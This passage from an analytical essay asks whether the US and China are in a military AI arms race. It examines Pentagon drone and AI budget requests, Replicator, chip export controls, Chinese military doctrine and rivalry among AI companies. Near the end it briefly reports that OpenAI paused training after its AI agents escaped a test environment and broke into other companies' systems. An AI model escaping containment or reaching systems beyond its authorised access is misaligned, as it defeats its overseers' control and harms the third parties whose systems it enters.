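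Wallace's test would have missed much of this. US defence spending rose only about 3 per cent a year, from $49.6 billion in fiscal 1961 to $54.8 billion in fiscal 1964, while the number of missiles multiplied. Missiles were a small part of the budget. Someone looking for an AI arms race therefore has to watch both total defence spending and the part spent on AI.

### From 0.7 per cent to a $54.6 billion request

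Scharre applied the test to AI in 2021. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of more than $700 billion. To raise the whole budget's growth from 5 to 10 per cent, AI spending would have had to increase by about $35 billion in one year, seven times what the Pentagon was then spending on AI research. Scharre concluded that the sums were nowhere near large enough for an arms race. That was a fair reading, although Wallace's thresholds concern how fast spending grows, and the 0.7 per cent figure only shows AI's share of the budget in a single year.

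In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to increase a single office's budget by more than that $35 billion. The office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, tests drones and the software that coordinates them with the companies that make them. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. That is about 3.8 per cent of the $1.45 trillion total defence request given in the Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

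The office's budget would have grown more than 240-fold, but most American drone spending had previously gone through other offices, so this increase is a poor measure of how fast the armed forces as a whole were moving into drones. A better comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon had sought for autonomous systems across all its branches in fiscal 2026, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The new request was about four times as large. Fourfold growth in a year still far exceeds Wallace's thresholds and anything in the British and German naval budgets.

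The drone money also excludes much of what the Pentagon wanted to spend on AI. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) lists a further $58.5 billion for AI and for a project to connect the commanders, sensors and weapons of all the services. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this includes $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal" and money for Maven, a system that helps analysts find targets. The $58.5 billion and the roughly $54 billion for autonomous systems together make up almost 8 per cent of the request, more than ten times the share Scharre used.

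The comparison with 2020 makes the case for an arms race look stronger than it is, for several reasons. Bloomberg Government counted research on AI, whereas the 2027 figures include command networks, computing infrastructure and drones. The budget line for drones covers "autonomous and remotely operated systems", and a remotely operated drone may contain no AI. Some of the money would also have remained available for years. If the Pentagon had spread the group's $54.6 billion over five years, for example, spending would have averaged about $11 billion a year, less than it had sought for all autonomous systems in 2026.

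The research label has also become less informative. The request classed the group's money as research and development, but Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's budget, told reporters that the group could also buy equipment with it, though not usually in large quantities. An analyst who added up budget lines to compare American military AI research in 2020 and 2027 would be comparing research spending with a mix of research and equipment spending.

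### What Congress has provided

Only $1 billion of the group's request was in the regular defence budget. The other $53.6 billion was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in each chamber. Jules Hurst, the acting head of the Pentagon's budget office, explained that the department has longer to commit such money, which he thought suited one-off increases and technology that changes quickly. Breaking Defense pointed out that the plan was also risky, because another reconciliation bill already looked unlikely.

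By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had released their versions of the budget, none of which included any of the $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) lists the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group first among the largest losses. Republicans were working on a smaller bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly to replace munitions and meet other needs from the war with Iran. On 23 November, Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation.

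The regular budget was unfinished too. Congress had funded the government only until 11 December, through a stopgap law that keeps agencies at existing funding levels. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican senator who expected another stopgap to last until February or March. The delay particularly harms programmes that depend on reconciliation money, because stopgap laws do not renew it.

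| Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Received in fiscal 2026** | $0.2 billion |
| **Requested for fiscal 2027** | $54.6 billion |
| **House committee's bill, June 2026** | $1 billion |
| **Senate committee's draft, November 2026** | $3 billion in additional funds |
| **Full-year funding passed by early December 2026** | None |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The Senate draft divides its $3 billion among the army, navy and other services, so the group might control little of it. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the total would be nearly 18 times what the group received the year before, but only about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted.

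The choice of figures matters as much for the defence budget as a whole. By Forecast International's count, the $1.1 trillion that the committees approved is about $91 billion more than the Pentagon received from all sources in fiscal 2026, an increase of 9 per cent before inflation. With the reconciliation money, the increase would have been about 44 per cent. If the final budget ends up closer to $1 trillion, as the headline of Beinart's report predicts, there will be almost no increase. A foreign ministry could draw opposite conclusions depending on whether it looked at the president's request or at what Congress seemed willing to pay.

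Budget requests matter because they show what a government would like to do and because rivals read them. But they are poor evidence of an arms race by themselves, since a military can't use drones that Congress has declined to buy.

### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The group grew out of Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in August 2023. Hicks wanted to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to overcome what she called China's biggest advantage, its "mass" of ships, missiles and people. The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon intended them particularly for the Pacific.

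Replicator is good evidence that fear of a rival can start a programme. But the fear was about the size of China's armed forces, and Hicks did not present the drones as an answer to Chinese AI. In the terms of Richardson's equations, the United States was reacting to China's arms, but with a different kind of weapon. Thousands of American drones heading for the Pacific can still frighten Chinese planners and give them a reason to build more drones or better defences against them, whatever Washington's original reason for buying them.

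Replicator was also small, at about $500 million a year. By its August 2025 deadline, it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The group that absorbed it therefore started with too few finished drones. It also inherited a plan for using them against China.

The Trump administration now wants a military command for autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, promised an organisation inside one of the existing commands. On 30 September he announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer with some of the powers of a separate armed service. According to a memo of 30 November, described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October.

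That timetable depends partly on Congress, which must authorise a command of this kind. *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee supported the idea in June. A defence policy bill does not supply the money, however, and the start-up funds were to come from reconciliation, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can still delegate powers he already has, the memo notes. A long delay would probably leave the headquarters with a commander and staff but fewer drones than planned.

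According to the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons. The mission statement does not mention a rival. The first American headquarters with a similar name belongs to Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America and the Caribbean, far from any likely battle with China. Both facts suggest that the government is not worried only about the Taiwan Strait.

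### Fear of China or lessons from Ukraine?

Officials explained the 2027 request mostly by citing current wars. Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in huge numbers, and new designs appear within weeks. Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States was learning from Ukraine and from its own war with Iran. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats, and also criticizes the armed forces for being slow to apply the lessons of modern battlefields.

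These motives are compatible. Hicks announced Replicator eighteen months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by then the war had shown what cheap drones could do. The Pentagon may have wanted more weapons because of China and learned from Ukraine which kinds to buy. But Wallace's definition requires the rivalry to have caused the abnormal growth, so whether it applies depends on how much the Pentagon would have sought to spend if China had posed no threat.

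The types of drones being bought could help to answer this. A small drone that flies 20 kilometres is useful in eastern Ukraine but could not cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. If most of the money went to such drones, the lessons of Ukraine would be the better explanation. Spending mostly on long-range aircraft and unmanned submarines would point to China. The public budget figures combine systems for air, land and sea, so they do not settle the question.

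Some of the money goes to defence against drones. The Pentagon asked for $21 billion for munitions, anti-drone technology and uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters, and the Senate draft adds $2 billion for a task force that protects bases from drones. Iran's drones have given American commanders an immediate reason to want these defences. In Jervis's terms, guns and jammers that protect a base should alarm other countries less than drones that could attack one.

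### What China spends

An arms race requires at least two countries to be building abnormally fast, and the evidence on China is much worse. The best public estimates of Chinese military AI spending come from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2019, they estimated that China spent between $300 million and $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018. Two years later, they searched the Chinese military's published purchase records for 2020, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

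The later figure was about 0.9 per cent of China's official defence budget, close to the 0.7 per cent that Scharre reported for the United States. The comparison is rough because the Georgetown researchers counted equipment in China, while Bloomberg Government counted research in the United States, and the same money buys more engineering in China. But nothing in the figures suggests that China was racing ahead in 2020.

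The estimates are weak evidence even for that year. Secret purchases do not appear in public records, so the researchers had to extrapolate from the contracts they could see. Chinese companies also dominate the world market for civilian drones, which an army can buy or adapt without labelling the purchase as AI. The estimates predate the war in Ukraine and the chatbots that drew both governments' attention to AI, so they cannot answer the main question, which is whether China has sped up since.

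China's total defence budget is easier to follow. The official figure rose by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than in his arms races. The Pentagon believes China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces. This hidden spending would make the total grow faster only if it were growing faster than the official budget.

Such wide ranges are dangerous because they can lead to the kind of error that began the missile gap. The highest Georgetown estimate for 2018 is nine times the lowest. If an American planner prepared for the highest while a Chinese planner knew the lowest was true, each would think the other unreasonable.

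### Where budgets are growing fastest

Judged by growth in total military spending, the clearest arms race of recent years is in Europe. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose military spending figures are the most widely used, estimated these changes for 2024, after inflation.

| | Military spending in 2024 | Growth since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia** | $149 billion | 38% |
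| **Germany** | $88.5 billion | 28% |
| **China** | $314 billion | 7% |
| **United States** | $997 billion | 6% |
| **Ukraine** | $64.7 billion | 3% |

Russia and Germany were far above Wallace's threshold, while the United States and China were below it. One year is too short to establish a trend, and much of Russia's increase paid for a war it was already fighting. Relying on growth alone can also mislead. Ukraine's spending barely rose because it was already devoting about a third of its economy to defence.

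Nobody has published a reliable figure for what Russia or Ukraine spends on military AI, but their drone production gives some idea of the scale. President Putin put Russia's 2024 output at about 1.5 million, and Ukraine's government put its own at more than 2 million. But human pilots steered most of these drones by remote control, so the figures measure a race in cheap aircraft better than a race in AI. Both sides still have a strong incentive to add AI, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. They would have that incentive even if neither the United States nor China had an AI industry.

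European governments mostly include AI in wider programmes. Britain's 2025 defence review, for example, promised more than £1 billion for a network that will use AI to connect sensors with weapons. The Russian threat explains such spending at least as well as competition with American or Chinese AI.

### Competing to put AI to use

The "adoption competition" that Scharre later described is hard to see in budgets. Armed forces can buy similar technology, much of it from commercial companies, but using it well takes training, new tactics and officers who know when to distrust a machine. These cost little compared with an aircraft carrier, and a general can postpone all of them while spending heavily on equipment.

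The American record since 2023 fits this description well. Replicator missed its target despite having money and the support of senior officials. According to the Senate committee, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in the July 2025 reconciliation act almost a year after Congress passed it. An extra $50 billion for drones might have met the same obstacles. The memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command seems to reflect awareness of the problem, since one of its earliest deadlines is for telling the services to create careers in robotics.

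Hegseth's staff named the project to set up the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. The battle is a good example of adoption, because the longbow was a simple weapon and the English advantage lay in archers who had practised for years. As Vincent notes, France still won the war, so the example also shows that a lead in one weapon may matter little in the end.

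## How Washington and Beijing have answered each other's moves

Budgets can show that two countries are arming at the same time, but not that either is reacting to the other. Strategy papers are better evidence because officials usually explain their reasons in them. A government that cites a rival's action and then changes its own plans was probably responding to it. If the change merely came after the rival's action, the government may have planned it already.

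### The Third Offset and its Chinese readers

On 15 November 2014, Chuck Hagel, then US Defense Secretary, launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's other strengths. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, lists nuclear weapons as the first offset, and stealth, precision weapons and the networks that connect them as the second. Hagel hoped to find the third in fields such as robotics, big data and autonomous systems. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik describes the plan as largely a technology strategy with a focus on autonomy and AI, though officials denied that it was mainly about technology.

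Hagel's reasons included the rise of China and Russia, uncertain budgets and the need for private companies' expertise, according to Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014). The strategy was therefore partly a response to China's missiles and sensors, which threatened American forces near its coast, rather than to Chinese AI. Those weapons were part of a military modernisation that Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, traces to the precision warfare the United States demonstrated in the Gulf War of 1991. Each government can therefore present its own actions as a response to the other's.

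According to Breaking Defense (2014), Hagel aimed to keep American military supremacy for another 20 years. Washington saw this as preserving the existing balance, but to Beijing it meant staying weaker for two more decades.

Chinese officers and academics soon wrote about the strategy. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a military academy, called it "Cold War thinking" in a journal whose publisher belongs to China's intelligence service. Two professors at air force colleges were calmer and, Wood reports, thought the Americans would have trouble keeping an edge because technology spreads easily.

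*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines all 140 articles in China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contain the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". Interest was minimal until 2015, then grew quickly. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they refer to it more often than to all other foreign countries combined. One engineer at a state-owned defence company wrote that Washington had released the Third Offset to widen its lead, and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

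These articles are direct evidence that the strategy alarmed people in China's defence establishment. But they do not represent the army's official position, and many of their authors worked for institutions that would gain from more spending on military AI. The worry also predates Hagel. A call for "some sense of urgency" about American progress appears in the oldest article, from 1988. Caution about adopting AI was rare, although two authors warned in 2022 that doing so hastily could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

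### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University drew a military lesson from the match, arguing that armies late to adopt machines or computer networks could catch up, but that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Anyone who believes this will see holding back while a rival advances as a disaster, which makes restraint much harder in a trust dilemma.

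Senior officers used the same example as Professor Hu. The Joint Staff Department, which helps China's top military body command the armed forces, cited AlphaGo's victory in the board game Go as proof of what AI could do for commanders. AlphaGo was a company's research project rather than a move by the American government, but China's military reacted to it because the same methods might one day help to plan a battle.

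The White House published two reports on AI policy in October 2016. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030 and to use AI in military command, simulation and equipment. The 140-article study says that China "swiftly emulated" the American approach, and cites analysts who found close similarities between the two countries' documents. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* notes that Chinese military writers' term "algorithmic warfare" also resembles the language of Robert Work, an American defense official.

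A government may copy a rival's plan because it looks like a good one, so copying alone doesn't show fear of the rival. The Hoover paper claims only that worry about Western AI prompted Beijing's support for the technology "to some extent". China had been funding AI research since the late 1980s. American progress probably affected the timing and form of the 2017 plan, but China might well have produced a national AI plan without that progress.

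### An American commission replies

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to the publication of China's plan. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as chairman and Work as vice-chairman. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

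This is the clearest exchange in the record. An American strategy worried Chinese military writers, Beijing adopted a national plan with military aims, and an American commission cited China's plans as a reason to do more. Robert Work was one of the main architects of the American strategy, the Third Offset, and also took part in the later American response. *Is China Pulling Off Its Own Offset Strategy* (The Diplomat, 2019) reports that he and a co-author argued that year that China had its own offset strategy, which included stealing technology, attacking the networks that American forces depend on and, more recently, seeking world leadership in AI for military use. Their argument could be right and the exchange could still be a security dilemma, because Chinese planners were responding in part to the strategy Work had helped design.

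The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government with that aim would still want a larger lead even if its rival stopped advancing.

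### Chip controls: protection or containment?

Three weeks later the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to the chips that companies use to train large AI models. From 7 October 2022, sellers needed a licence to export chips there that exceeded limits on computing power and on the speed at which chips exchange data. The rules also covered advanced chipmaking equipment and restricted Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories.

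The American export controls on advanced chips applied to all of China, not only to its armed forces. The Commerce Department said China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. China's official policy of military-civil fusion calls for companies and the military to share technology, and a chip sold to a shopping website can end up in a military laboratory. American officials who wanted to keep these chips from the military therefore had good reason to think that only a nationwide rule would work.

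Beijing took the same breadth as a sign that the target was China's economy. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of trying to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", and in March 2023 President Xi Jinping spoke of "all-round containment". Sullivan's speech had made that conclusion easy to draw, as did later reporting on the Biden administration. Transformer cites Axios journalists who talked to senior officials and concluded that the administration had designed all its AI policies to stop China from getting ahead.

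Both readings have support, because the controls could protect American forces only by holding back Chinese technology. Jervis described this problem, in which other states cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. Washington might have made its purpose clearer by controlling only sales to military buyers, but it would then have had to trust what Chinese companies said about who was using the chips.

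Some of Beijing's replies are easy to identify. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington expanded its export controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. But these replies were part of a trade dispute and added nothing to China's military power.

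### Did the controls make China try harder?

China's drive to make its own chips could matter far more for an arms race, but it began long before the controls. In 2014 the government created a national investment fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund, and has since added two larger phases.

| Phase of the Big Fund | Capital | Recent American measures |
|---|---|---|
| **First, 2014** | 139 billion yuan | None on this scale |
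| **Second, October 2019** | 204 billion yuan | Export restrictions on Huawei, May 2019 |
| **Third, May 2024** | 344 billion yuan | Chip controls of October 2022, tightened in October 2023 |

The second phase was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. The faster growth fits the view that American pressure made China try harder. But Xi was already calling for technological self-reliance before October 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT the following month gave governments a new reason to want chips.

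Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, calls the controls misguided. David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but the argument is sound within limits, because Chinese companies had little reason to help Huawei improve its chips while they could buy the best American ones.

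But there is also evidence that the chip controls hurt Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power, since they have fewer chips and less capital.

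The two sides are partly measuring different things, because controls can reduce what China is able to build while increasing how hard it tries. Richardson's equations show how these effects might cancel out. In the first example, with reaction terms of 1, fatigue terms of 2 and grievances of 10, each country's arms settled at 10 units. If controls make building more expensive for China and raise its fatigue term to 2.5, its arms settle at 7.5. If they also raise its grievance from 10 to 15, its arms return to 10, and so do America's. An observer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the controls had done nothing, although China was more hostile and paying more for the same arms.

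Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. It later permitted exports of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. After Washington allowed the H20 again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, citing security risks. Lifting the controls might therefore no longer end China's effort to replace American chips, even if the controls helped speed it up.

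### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. R1 cannot have been the reason, because the Republican Party had promised six months earlier to repeal the order. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it.

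On 23 January, Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, four days before alarm about DeepSeek's R1 model wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value. The panic therefore did not prompt the order, although DeepSeek probably influenced the plan's contents. The plan, published in July, encouraged American companies to release models that anyone can download, as DeepSeek had done. It also raised concerns about political censorship in Chinese models.

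R1 is also poor evidence of a Chinese government move. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and nothing in the public record shows that Beijing ordered the model. The company trained R1's base model on Nvidia chips designed to comply with the export limits that Washington set in October 2022 and tightened a year later. AlphaGo had frightened Chinese officers in much the same way in 2016. In both cases, people in one country treated a private company's work as a sign of the other country's national power.

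Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that its opening declaration of a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that one country's language can weaken the case for restraint in the other, even if neither government changes its budget.

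### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy uses the phrase "In the AI arms race" in a passage about building software from replaceable parts, and seems to take the race for granted. Hegseth also wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what its users intend.

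Hegseth's instructions require the armed forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law, and his list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. One of seven priority projects develops ways to fight with and against AI-enabled forces, while another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Scharre warned in 2021 that talk of an arms race could lead militaries to cut back on testing. In 2026 Hegseth used the phrase while making it easier for the armed forces to do so.

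The memo's public text never mentions China. Hegseth referred only to "adversaries" and cited no specific action by any of them, although the memo's classified annex may be more specific. In a speech at SpaceX that month, reported in The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy*, he said that potential adversaries were "running a wartime arms race". He was expressing a fear there, but he still wasn't responding to an identifiable move.

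Hegseth also wrote that the United States was ahead and must build on its lead. A government that hurries while it believes it is winning may want dominance for its own sake, or it may fear that a lead in software will vanish within months, as the lead of OpenAI's o1 did. The memo supports both explanations, since Hegseth wrote of "Military AI Dominance" and of what the armed forces needed "to stay ahead".

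Trump has made a similar argument about regulation. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). By November he sounded more flexible, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

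That condition leaves some room for an agreement, because a president who objects only to falling far behind could accept limits that also applied to China. But Trump defended it by wrongly saying that China had no such restrictions. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass security assessments before offering many AI services to the public. Those rules are mainly about political content and do little to restrain the army. A president who knew this might still worry about China, but he would have less reason to think that any American rule puts the country at a disadvantage.

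### What does China want?

Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, partly on the basis of work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. He argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of these actors believe the story and others profit from it.

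In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had not made it a national goal. Government policy concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, to move the economy beyond cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a giant state project like the Manhattan Project.

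Later documents mostly fit this account. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also has not centralised control of the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require. The Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so it adds evidence but not an independent judgement.

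American institutions have sometimes gone well beyond such evidence. In 2024, the first recommendation of a congressional commission on China was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare". Like Arbel and Tokson, Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the narrative of a race could become self-fulfilling.

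The argument's weakness is that a country short of chips would behave much the same whether or not it wanted to race. Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and practical uses partly because they cannot buy enough computing power. If the export controls produced some of the restraint Ó hÉigeartaigh observes, China could act more ambitiously without them. Leaders may also change their minds quickly as the technology improves.

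### The case that China seeks military dominance

Evidence about AGI is also a poor guide to a government's plans for weapons. A government can doubt that superintelligence is near and still want the best drones, targeting systems and command software. The strongest evidence that China wants to dominate military AI is its doctrine and the projects its armed forces fund.

At the Communist Party congress in October 2017, Xi told China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to speed up "intelligentization", their term for building AI into every part of warfare. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 repeated the instruction. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligentization as the focus of recent PLA reforms. According to the Hoover paper, PLA strategists expect "intelligence dominance" to decide future wars. Lieutenant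 General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, called AI "a rare strategic opportunity" to leap ahead. That ambition goes further than the wish to catch up expressed throughout the 140 articles.

China has also funded the technology. The Hoover paper describes the world's largest test site for uncrewed vessels and a state-owned defence company that flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones. The military's equipment department funded research on using AI to analyse underwater sound, which could help to find submarines, and a naval fund paid for software that spots ships in satellite images. Baidu, a leading technology company, and a defence institute set up a laboratory for military command systems. China's Military Museum has a display of a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. Together with the 343 contracts that the Georgetown researchers found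 for 2020, these projects show that China is acting on its doctrine.

It is unclear how far the PLA has got with military AI. An observer at a drone display cannot tell how autonomous the drones are. The PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentized" war, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, and it keeps the term deliberately vague. Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve* reports that most Chinese and many foreign analysts thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI in 2023.

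The museum's swarm also shows how hard it is to infer a state's aims from its weapons. The swarm could reach an American carrier only if the carrier were fairly near China, so Chinese officers can regard the weapon as defensive. But if the carrier were there to stop an invasion of Taiwan, the swarm would be supporting an attack. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and has never renounced force, so it wants to change the existing order over Taiwan. It can also fear the United States, since a state can be both greedy and insecure, as Glaser points out.

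Talk of "dominance" is weak evidence of aggression on either side, since Hegseth's memo used the word as freely as Chinese strategists do. China's behaviour if it draws level would be better evidence. If the PLA mainly wants to catch up, its build-up should slow once it believes it has done so, unless the Americans speed up again. If it wants dominance, it should keep accelerating. The two motives will be hard to tell apart, however, because the Pentagon is unlikely to stop advancing while China catches up.

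### Replies that nobody can measure

Any estimate of how much the chip controls added to the Big Fund's third phase, worth 344 billion yuan, depends on a guess about what Beijing would have spent without them. If the third phase would still have been 47 per cent larger than the second, matching the earlier growth, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, and the controls would explain the remaining 44 billion, or about $6 billion. But the second phase came five months after the restrictions on Huawei, so the earlier growth may also have been partly a response to American pressure. The controls would explain 140 billion yuan if the third phase would otherwise have been the same size as the second, and none of the increase if Beijing would have spent the full 344 billion in response to ChatGPT alone.

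The public record shows the order of events and the reasons officials gave. It does not show which of these figures is right, because that depends on what China would have spent if it could still buy the best American chips.

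## How competition between companies feeds the race

Companies, not the US or Chinese governments, build frontier models, and they compete primarily with each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI "is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". If so, OpenAI has more reason to worry about Anthropic than about DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Anthropic would keep hurrying even if the two governments settled their differences.

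### Why no company wants to stop first

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

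Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, which is the usual term. People who ask for a way to slow down together are describing a trust dilemma, in which each company would stop if it trusted the others to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would sign a statement calling for a joint slowdown and then keep racing after the others had stopped. Signing is easy, so it does not show which dilemma the companies face.

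A company content with its market position still faces a status-quo dilemma. If it pauses for six months, customers may switch to a better model, researchers may leave to work on newer systems elsewhere, and investors will ask why they paid for idle data centres. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so many shareholders would share that concern.

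Competing companies are only partly like rival states. American companies, unlike states, have courts and a government above them. A law that applied to every American developer would remove each company's fear that its American rivals would continue if it stopped. Defeat is also less final for a company than for a state, because a company's owners can sell it or move into another business.

The pursuit of profit can make a company race even when nothing threatens it, and can also make it stop. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) reports that investors increasingly question the sums going into AI infrastructure. A fall in the market could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones, and the race between companies would then slow even if no government felt safer.

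Competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. This works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. As Anthropic's CEO, Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe this account. Rivals will also copy a practice that attracts staff more readily than one that delays them by months.

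Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, and again in September after a second escape. On 30 November, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

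These cases show that companies can resist the pressure to race. But OpenAI was reacting to accidents, and Anthropic held back the release of its models rather than all work on them. Anthropic was also doing well, and in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described it as the company winning the AI race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead pauses regardless of what its rival does, while the laggard races. A pause by a struggling company would be stronger evidence that companies can hold back despite competition.

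### Refusing military work

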